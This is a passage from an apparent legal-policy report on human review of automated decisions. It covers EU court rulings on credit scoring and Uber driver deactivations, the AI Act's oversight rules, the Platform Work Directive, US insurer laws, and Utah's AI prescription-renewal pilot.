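The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, firms could get around Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another make the decision. Producing such a score is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously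 doubted that German law provided one, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their production. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had determined this refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements.

The judges, however, wrote little about "solely". They noted that nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and considered the condition met. They did not explain what a bank officer has to do for a refusal to count as her own decision.

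The ruling gives some support to the argument for a common floor, because a single agency may supply many competing lenders and a duty on the agency affects all of them at once. It also gives regulators something easier to measure than whether an officer read a file. A bank's records show how many applicants with low scores still received a loan, and if almost none did, the score probably decided the outcome. But this measure can mislead, because a careful officer with a good scoring system will also refuse most applicants with low scores, so banks with real and token review may have similar figures.

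The SCHUFA ruling also does not require any lender to hire a loan officer. If an exception covers the agency's scoring, lenders can continue as before. If none does, the agency has to persuade lenders to rely less on the score, and it may accept their written promise to do so because it cannot see how they make decisions.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

An applicant can contest a refusal only if she knows the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had led it to treat her as unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, but from the information it provided, she appeared to have very good credit.

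An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given a proper explanation. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted this. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the result.

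The CJEU chose a more modest standard. It recognised a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and how it reached its result, but held that a formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, she might be told that she would have passed at the same address if she had been five years older.

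Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that does so must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austrian law could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

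The judgment makes the right to contest a decision more useful, since an applicant who knows that her address counted against her has something specific to tell a reviewer. More people may also ask for a review. But the dispute was over a 10-euro phone contract, and more than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's answer. Very few customers would be as persistent, so a firm can staff its appeals desk for a small number of cases.

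### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The fullest judicial test of human involvement came in three linked cases that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided on 4 April 2023. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about their algorithms. One case concerned how Uber matched passengers with drivers, set prices and rated drivers. In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an earning profile and the allocation of rides. The third case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

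The drivers wanted information rather than reinstatement, but the word "solely" still mattered because the court held that the GDPR's right to meaningful information about an automated decision covers only the decisions described in Article 22 (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, "Explain it to me one more time"). If a person had taken a meaningful part in closing the accounts, Uber would not have had to give the drivers an explanation of the algorithm.

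Uber argued that people had done so. It said that its software flagged possible fraud, and a specialist team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. Two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this description as proof of meaningful human involvement, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its investigations were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The drivers had lost their income from Uber without any personal contact or chance to respond, as WageIndicator reports, and the review team worked remotely from Krakow. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It also had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, according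 to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. Three of the four drivers in this case won, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati.

The judges found that Uber had not proved that the Krakow team made a difference, not that the team never read a file. This approach is more practical than reconstructing a reviewer's thinking, because the firm has the records and the driver does not. A company whose reviewers regularly clear flagged drivers can show it with a spreadsheet. But a company could also keep a few well-documented cases of cleared drivers for the judges and approve the other flags without reading the files, unless the court asked how many files there were and how long each took.

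The rest of the outcome also mostly favoured the drivers. The court ordered the companies to provide information about matching, pricing and fraud scores, and rejected their claim that trade secrets justified withholding everything. According to Metikoš, they had to disclose the factors they used and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied, and the ADCU puts the resulting penalty at 584,000 euros.

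Metikoš welcomes the explanations but criticises the limit to solely automated decisions. Often a person makes the final decision with crucial support from software, and the people affected would benefit from an explanation then too. Austria's data protection authority granted one in 2020 for a decision that was not solely automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a firm can avoid the duty to explain by adding a sincere but easily swayed reviewer, while the person affected may get the same result. That person might be better off with an openly automated decision, an explanation and a right to appeal.

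In 2026 Uber received an 825-million-euro fine connected with automated decisions, and the Dutch foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against it. The foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention, and that no exception applies. If a court agrees, the consequences would go well beyond account closures. A platform closes relatively few accounts, so people could plausibly review each one, but nobody can review the allocation of a ride while the passenger waits. Uber would have to fit these decisions into an exception, change how it distributes work, or stop making decisions of this kind.

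### Three borderline arrangements

A bank officer might receive only an applicant's name, a score of 41 out of 100 and a recommendation to refuse, which she has the power to overrule. Under the 2018 guidelines, a refusal would still be solely automated, because she lacks the data a reviewer is supposed to consider. If she could open the full file but rarely did, the Amsterdam judges would probably ask the bank for cases in which opening it had changed the result.

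The case is harder if an officer reads every file and still agrees with the score in 98 cases out of 100. Her involvement is meaningful under the guidelines, so the bank's refusal is not solely automated. But the score may still play a determining role in the sense used in SCHUFA, which would make the agency's calculation a solely automated decision even though a person reviewed the result. The CJEU did not discuss this possibility. The agency's score should not count as decisive if the officer would have refused the same people without it, but to prove that, the bank would need officers to review some files without seeing the score.

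Another lender lets software send all refusals and employs a person only for appeals. Each refusal is solely automated because it takes effect before anyone has looked at it. The arrangement is lawful only if the lender can rely on an exception, in which case the appeals desk meets the requirement in the third paragraph. A lender without a valid exception is in breach even if its appeals officer is excellent and reverses half the refusals she sees. A reversal rate that high would suggest that many applicants who never appealed should also have received a loan.

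In the last arrangement, a credit committee meets each quarter and decides that the software should refuse everyone who scores below 40. Its members have authority and expertise, and their choice affects every applicant. Baum and Laux would count the committee as on the loop, because their definitions include people who set a system's limits in advance. But the committee's role does not count as human involvement under Article 22, because the guidelines call for someone who considers the individual applicant's data and can change the decision about her. If setting a threshold were enough, the Article would cover almost nothing, since somebody chooses the threshold in nearly every automated system. Even the preamble's example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, normally depends on a threshold.

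Many lenders would find it natural to combine these arrangements. Software could refuse everyone below 40, approve everyone above 70 and send the rest to officers, whose judgement is most likely to be worth the expense in those cases. The lender could truthfully advertise experienced credit officers with full files and real authority, but an applicant who scored 39 would still have received a solely automated refusal.

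## The EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

Lending software that refuses everyone who scores below 40 also falls under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The GDPR regulates the decision about the applicant, while the AI Act regulates the system that produces it, much as product safety law regulates a lift. With few exceptions, the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, but not that they review each decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive, also adopted in 2024, protects couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps. For a narrow set of decisions, those to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, it requires a human to decide each case.

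### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are of two kinds. The first kind is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives lifts and toys as examples of such products. The second kind has a purpose within one of eight areas, which HumanXAI (2026) lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and the management of workers, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice. The second kind includes software that ranks job applicants and most software that scores loan applicants.

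The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the category of safety components. A component that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the eight areas and August 2028 for products.

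### What providers and deployers must do

The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the Act's rule on oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended, the provider can build safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The provider must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

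1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
2. stay alert to automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

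The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system from one of the eight areas to make or help make decisions about them. People subject to high-risk systems also have a right to a meaningful explanation from the deployer, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026). This partly answers Metikoš's objection to the Amsterdam judgment, because the right to an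 explanation under the AI Act does not depend on the decision being solely automated.

The Act does not set a minimum number of overseers, a maximum number of decisions per overseer, or a minimum amount of training, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Firms may be tempted to settle for paperwork. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms asked to document how human oversight works in practice point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Such a chart shows who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person has ever overridden the system or would know when to.

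Banks and other financial institutions meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. They must still assign a competent overseer, but their financial supervisors may judge the monitoring by rules that were not written with AI in mind. The July amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Firms previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now only have to take measures to support their understanding. They must still give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training.

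An overseer can be competent only if someone can tell her how the system behaves. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with the compliance and software teams of an Italian bank, examined recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose language model. The tool's provider must comply with the high-risk rules, but the company behind the model may not give it the technical information it needs, in which case the employer that buys the tool knows even less. If a recruiter asks why the tool gave two similar applicants very different scores, the employer and the provider may both be unable to explain. She can still override a score, but she has little basis for deciding when to do so.

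### Why nobody has to read each file

Punzi and colleagues describe the usual steps of automated recruitment. Software extracts facts from CVs, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, from which recruiters choose. Suppose a company receives 6,000 applications a week and its software shortlists 300. Recruiters make every hiring decision, but nobody looks at the other 5,700 applications.

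The company can comply with the AI Act by appointing one trained overseer for ten hours a week. She might compare rejection rates for men and women, read a sample of rejected CVs, and investigate whenever the software suddenly rejected everyone from one university. If she found a fault, she could stop the system and reinstate applicants. If the company instead had to spend five minutes reviewing every rejected application, it would need 475 hours a week, or about 12 full-time recruiters.

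The wording of Article 14 supports this reading. It lists five abilities that the overseer must have, and the power to override an output "in any particular situation" does not oblige her to examine every output. The drafters could have required approval of individual decisions, as they did elsewhere in the same article for one kind of system. The company must still comply with the GDPR, and because its rejections are solely automated, it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of that regulation.

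In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 calls for a switch, not a gate. A switch is "corrective" because the process runs without the overseer, and a gate is "constitutive" because the process cannot produce a decision without her. A recruiter who does nothing holds up all 5,700 rejections if the computer needs her approval, but lets them all through if it only gives her limited time to veto. An older scale of automation understates this difference by placing the two arrangements only one level apart.

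The timing of oversight also matters. The company could hold its rejections until Friday and have the overseer check them that afternoon, when she could still save a good applicant. It could also send rejections at once and have her study the week's results on Friday. Baum and Laux call the second arrangement asynchronous, because her corrections change how the system treats later applicants. The first is much better for an applicant the system rejects on Monday, but Article 14 may well allow either, depending on the risks, because it requires oversight while the system is in use and mentions both overriding and reversing outputs.

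Baum and Laux argue against ranking human approval of each decision above the power to intervene, so they prefer Article 14 of the AI Act to Article 22 of the GDPR. They read Article 22 as concerned with whether a person took part in the decision, and Article 14 as concerned with whether the overseer is effective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and whose position lets her reduce its risks substantially. Their comparison is fair to the text of both articles, but less fair to Article 22 as authorities and courts have applied it. The 2018 guidelines already reject fabricated involvement, and the Amsterdam judges required Uber to prove that its reviewers made a difference. No court has yet had the same opportunity to say how much effort an effective overseer must make under Article 14.

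### Two people for each match

Article 14 requires human approval before anyone acts on a system's output for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium could lawfully use face recognition to find banned fans, two trained employees would each have to confirm a match before stewards turned the visitor away.

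The word "separately" matters because two employees who each miss one false match in five will both miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are independent. If the second employee sees that the first has confirmed the match and simply agrees, the pair will still miss one in five. The stadium would pay two people in either case, and its records would look the same unless they showed what the second employee could see.

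The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption may remove the second check where a mistake does most harm. The Act still bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system, whether it uses live cameras or searches recorded images later. An officer therefore has to contribute something to the decision to arrest, but the Act does not specify how much, which leaves the same uncertainty as the word "solely" in Article 22.

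### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system used in one of the eight areas escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as copying dates and qualifications from CVs into a table. It may improve something a person has already done, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter. It may look for patterns in earlier human decisions, for example by flagging that a recruiter has recently become much stricter, provided that it does not replace or influence completed assessments without proper human review. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by translating foreign certificates before a recruiter reads them.

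A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. In SCHUFA the CJEU treated credit scoring as profiling, and it is very hard to describe ranking job applicants by suitability as anything but profiling. A provider of such a system therefore cannot claim the exemption by calling its score "preparation" for a human decision.

The provider claims the exemption itself, without needing an authority's approval first. It must write down why the system is not high-risk before selling it, register itself and the system in an EU database, and show its reasoning to national authorities if they request it. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration, but legislators kept it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplifies what providers have to enter, and its preamble describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

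Summaries are likely to be the difficult cases. Software could condense a 40-page application for a housing benefit into half a page of facts without scoring the applicant, and its provider might sincerely regard this as preparation. If the official reads only the half page, omitting a disabled child can decide the outcome. The system would then materially influence the decision and should not be exempt. But the provider assesses the system before it reaches the market, when the provider can't see how busy officials will use it. If the provider wrongly claims the exemption, it may build in no means of oversight, and the housing office may appoint no overseer, because both believe the high-risk rules do not apply.

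The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on these questions, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft later. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of the year. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, says the draft treats the four conditions as exhaustive. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, notes that the guidelines are not binding and concern only whether a system is high-risk. They therefore will not cover how a company's overseer should spend her ten hours.

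### The missing standard

European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard on human oversight at the Commission's request, which is meant to fill in more of the detail. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that complies with it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities then have the burden of proving otherwise. Providers therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard and little reason to do more.

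The draft standard is at an early stage. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, describes an earlier plan that combined logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, but oversight now has its own part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German institute's entry for the draft, lists 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The drafters must then address the comments and adopt a final text, which the Commission has to review. According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard is not specific to any sector. A standard that covers exam marking, border control and lending can hardly set the number of files one person can oversee in an hour, although that number would matter most to a firm deciding how many people to employ.

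The Act also has providers check their own compliance for all systems in the eight areas except some biometric ones, which need an outside assessor. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other systems. Until it does, a recruitment tool can reach employers without an independent test of whether a recruiter can understand and override it.

### Decisions that only a person may take

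The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers work that people find through apps and websites. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* cites the EU institutions' figure of more than 28 million people who stand to benefit. The Directive seeks to clarify whether these workers are employees, and it restricts how platforms may use automated systems to manage them. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, the kind of decision at issue in the Uber case in Amsterdam.

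The reservation is stronger than Article 22 in one respect. Under the GDPR, Uber could try to justify an automated account closure by arguing that it was necessary for its contract with the driver, or that the driver had consented. Neither argument would help if the law reserved the closure to a person. The Directive also makes it unnecessary to ask whether losing an account is significant enough for the protection to apply.

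The Directive is less clear about how much the person has to do. If the agreement of Uber's two specialists counts as a human decision, Uber might have complied without changing anything. But national courts could apply the Amsterdam judges' test to the new rule and ask platforms to prove that their reviewers make a difference. A platform might also avoid the decisions reserved for humans by leaving a courier's account open but sending her almost no deliveries. A court would then have to decide whether this counted as a restriction.

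The Directive works through national laws, so couriers depend on their governments to put it into effect. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to do so, according to *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) by Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. It is not yet clear how many will meet the deadline, but accounts from several countries suggest that some will struggle. O'Byrne's *A Practical Roadmap for Employer Compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* reported that Ireland had begun work on the legislation. *From gig to guarantee*, an undated overview by the law firm CMS, reported that Hungary had taken no steps. Germany was still debating how to implement the Directive when Internet Policy Review described the conflicting views of unions, employers and scholars there. The employment lawyers Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, also emphasise that it is uncertain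 what governments will do. States may go beyond the Directive's minimum standards, so platforms could face stricter rules in some countries than in others even after all of them have acted.

### The two laws as common floors

The AI Act applies to far more systems, while the Directive requires more for each decision it covers. The table compares them and lists the two-person check separately.

| | AI Act, general oversight | AI Act, two-person check | Platform Work Directive |
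|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need a person | None individually | Each identification that the deployer acts on | Each restriction, suspension or closure of an account |
| Cost of one more decision | Almost nothing | The time of at least two people | The time of at least one person |
| Easiest thing to inspect | Whether the deployer has appointed and trained an overseer | Whether two people confirmed the match before anyone acted | Whether a person decided before the account closed |
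| Cheapest pretence | An overseer who never looks | A second person who copies the first | A person who approves every closure unread |

The Directive's duty is easier to verify, at least on its face. If an account closed at 14:02 and the first person opened the case at 14:10, the platform broke the rule. General oversight leaves no such trace. Baum and Laux observe that an overseer who watches an output and rightly lets it stand makes no causal difference to it. The records of a careful overseer and an absent one may therefore be identical for months if the system makes few mistakes. An inspector could insert a plainly wrong output and see whether the overseer stops it, but that takes more work than reading timestamps.

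The costs of general oversight and individual human decisions differ just as sharply. In the recruitment example, ten hours of oversight spread over 5,700 rejections comes to about six seconds each, or three if applications doubled and the overseer's hours stayed the same. If a platform's software flags 400 accounts for closure each week, and a person needs half an hour to read the evidence, hear the courier and decide each case, the platform needs 200 hours of work a week, or five full-time employees. It needs ten if the number of flags doubles. General oversight is a nearly fixed cost, so it burdens small firms more than large ones and gives neither much reason to automate fewer decisions.

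A duty that costs less to comply with is at least easier to enforce. Suppose a full-time employee costs 50,000 euros a year. The employer saves 12,500 euros a year by doing without its overseer, and the platform saves 250,000 by doing without its five reviewers. If a regulator catches one offender in twenty each year, a fine of more than 250,000 euros is enough to deter the employer, but deterring the platform takes a fine of more than 5 million. The platform therefore has more reason to cheat. It could keep most of its savings by using token reviewers, and its timestamps would still be in order.

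General oversight under the AI Act nevertheless makes it easier to comply in name only. Even a platform's token reviewer must sign off on a decision about a particular courier, who knows she has lost her account and has good reason to ask what the reviewer considered. When an overseer under the Act neglects her work, no particular applicant can identify when the overseer should have acted. As Baum and Laux say, the Act's requirement of effective oversight is more demanding in principle than a requirement that a human decide. But it will remain hard to enforce until a standard or a court defines "effective" in measurable terms.

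Many platforms will have to comply with both laws, because the AI Act's high-risk areas include the management of workers. A delivery company could let software allocate a million deliveries a week under one person's supervision, but would need a person to decide each of its 400 account closures. The company could give both jobs to the same employee, but Baum and Laux warn that someone who is part of a process may lose the critical distance she needs to oversee it. An employee who has approved closures all week on the software's recommendation is badly placed to notice that it mostly flags couriers who work at night. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent of the daily decisions review the overall pattern. This would cost more but would also give the company a way to detect token reviewers.

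## Doctors and lawyers: sign-off by a licensed professional

Sign-off by a professional rests on licensing, which is much older than any law about software. The state reserves certain acts, such as prescribing a drug or representing someone in court, for licensed people, and a licensing body can suspend or expel those who perform them badly. A clinic that let software prescribe would break the law however good the software was. The same law applies to its rivals, so licensing sets the same minimum requirement for all of them.

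The threat of losing a licence can deter a doctor from signing files unread more strongly than a fine on the company, as an example with invented numbers shows. An insurer employs two doctors at 250,000 dollars a year each to review refusals of treatment. It could dismiss one and have the other sign twice as many files, most of them unread. If the only risk is a fine of 1 million dollars, this is profitable unless the chance of detection in a year exceeds 25 percent. If the doctor would also lose her licence, and could earn only 80,000 dollars a year in other work for the 20 years until she retires, detection would cost her 3.4 million dollars. She would want compensation for that risk, which brings the insurer's total exposure to 4.4 million dollars. Dismissing the second doctor then stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches about 6 percent.

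The result depends on the licensing board revoking the licence. If the board only sends a letter of reprimand, the threshold rises back towards 25 percent. The insurer can also look for a doctor who is close to retirement and has little to lose. Boards' authority over doctors who make insurance decisions has not always been clear. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation argued that he had not been practising medicine. An Arizona appeal court disagreed and let the state's medical board review his decision.

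### Refusals of treatment

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied this approach to health insurers' software since January 2025. Insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary, and many use software to do it. Under the Act, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may assist, but it may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it.

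California had already reserved such refusals for clinicians, so the Act mainly ruled out the argument that the old rule did not apply to programs because they are not people. Insurers can still approve treatment automatically, so the cost of review falls on refusals, which they have the least commercial reason to check. The European Commission made the same distinction between approvals and refusals for credit scores in 1992.

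Other states have worded their laws differently. In 2025, Texas barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska forbids insurers to use an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal, which is open to the same arguments as the word "solely" in GDPR Article 22. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal personally, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording best describes what a reviewer should do, but an inspector can't see whether a doctor exercised independent judgement or clicked through to the next file.

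Private Medicare Advantage plans cover about half of the Americans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Federal rules require a physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field to review a decision before such a plan refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to assist them, but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances and not on a larger data set alone.

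In January 2026 the same agency began a six-state experiment called WISeR in the traditional, publicly run part of Medicare. Technology companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments in advance, and a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies receive a share of the savings from refusals. A clinician who reads carefully and approves more requests therefore reduces the income of the company that pays her, and her licence is the main safeguard against that pressure. None of these laws sets a minimum time per file, and a signature alone is weak evidence of careful review, as ProPublica's 2023 report on Cigna doctors who signed refusals in bulk suggests.

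### Devices that diagnose without a clinician

Regulators have let software replace the clinician in a few kinds of diagnosis. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result that no clinician has to interpret. It checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A family doctor's staff take the pictures, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

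According to the FDA, the device correctly identified 87.4 percent of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, it will find about 87 and miss 13. It will also refer about 95 people without it. A specialist's review will catch those needless referrals, but nobody will examine the 13 missed patients until their next test. The screening may still be a great improvement for people who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

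In 2022, Oxipit obtained European approval for software that reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only when it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists still read every X-ray on which the software finds an abnormality or gives an uncertain result. This is the reverse of SB 1120, under which software may approve the care a doctor requests but only a person may refuse it. The difference makes sense because a patient knows when an insurer has refused her and can object, but she has no way of knowing that a normal X-ray report is wrong.

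When no clinician signs off, someone else has to answer for mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR took out malpractice insurance for its device. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation in the United States, adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors. This gives a wronged patient someone to sue, but a company that pays for its mistakes through insurance premiums is like the insurer that faces only a fine.

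The way health systems pay for care may add to the pressure. Software costs a lot to develop but almost nothing for each additional patient (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). American doctors receive a fee for each service, and in July 2026 Medicare proposed paying separately for 21 kinds of software-based service, including the retinal test. With a fee per use, nearly all the money from each additional use would be profit.

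### Who may prescribe

In the United States, normally only doctors, some nurse practitioners and physician assistants may prescribe drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Federal law lets pharmacists dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed to administer them, and the states decide which practitioners qualify. Some states have extended the right to other professions. Utah, for example, has given limited prescribing powers to psychologists and pharmacists.

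A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, would let an AI system count as a prescribing practitioner too, if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee. Utah has already allowed software to renew prescriptions, through a contract that its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and licensing division signed in October 2025 with Doctronic, a health technology company. The state legislature created the office in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox.

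The contract, which Utah published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with a national database of prescriptions, then asks whether the medicine works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects or the recommended blood tests. It then either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

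Doctronic received several exemptions in return for following the contract. The licensing division agreed not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the software's renewals, and not to discipline clinicians who only lend their names to those renewals as the "named prescriber". The prescription still carries a licensed professional's name, but the division won't discipline her if she hasn't read it, which defeats the purpose of requiring her signature. The state may have kept the name because federal law still requires pharmacists to have an order from a licensed practitioner.

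The state's promise doesn't protect anyone from a patient's lawsuit. Utah has since signed similar contracts, and the law firm Holland & Knight notes that they provide no shield from liability and do not change the professional standard of care. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the standard of a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But four researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), found that the company's terms of service deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship, limit damages, and require patients to settle disputes individually by arbitration. The state also exempted the company from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and give patients access to them, so a patient who wanted to prove a mistake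 might have little evidence to show an arbitrator.

### What Utah asked for in exchange

The state replaced the doctor's signature with human review that declines in stages. Physicians check the renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent each month. Press reports have described the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if the reports are right, physicians would have to check at least 2,250 renewals before the software could act alone in all of them.

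Doctronic must also send the state monthly figures on how often physicians agree with its software, and report any complaint or harm it learns of. It must tell patients they are dealing with AI, and patients may ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from software and may refer it to a physician. The state can cancel the contract at any time, for any reason. A small clinic where a doctor renews prescriptions by phone has no comparable duty to measure how often another doctor would disagree.

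Doctronic has a strong reason to leave the first stage. It charges patients 4 dollars for a renewal. If a physician's time costs 150 dollars an hour and each check takes three minutes, a check costs 7.50 dollars, nearly twice the fee. Checking one renewal in ten would cost 75 cents per renewal. The business therefore works only if most of the review ends. That gives Doctronic a reason both to make its software accurate and to present its results as favourably as it can.

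Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. A physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, and a second physician reviewed the ones she disagreed with. The company's headline figure of 97 percent is the share of renewal recommendations that at least one of the two found appropriate. Of every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed 720. About 65 of those would have gone to a second physician, who would have agreed with the software in about 43. In the 28 percent of cases where the software did not approve renewal, physicians thought it was right to hold back in 69 percent and too cautious in the rest.

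These figures count a disagreement between two doctors in the software's favour. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. They could notice a poor conclusion drawn from a patient's answers, but not a recent hospital stay that she had forgotten. The researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* raise the same problem about the software itself, since nothing public shows that it can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Its list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine whose dose depends on blood tests, and the software asks the patient whether she has had them.

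There were 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the software completed fewer than 600 of them, according to later data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarises. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the software on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2 percent of that group. Doctronic reports no harm to patients. The state has started its own check with ten volunteer clinicians.

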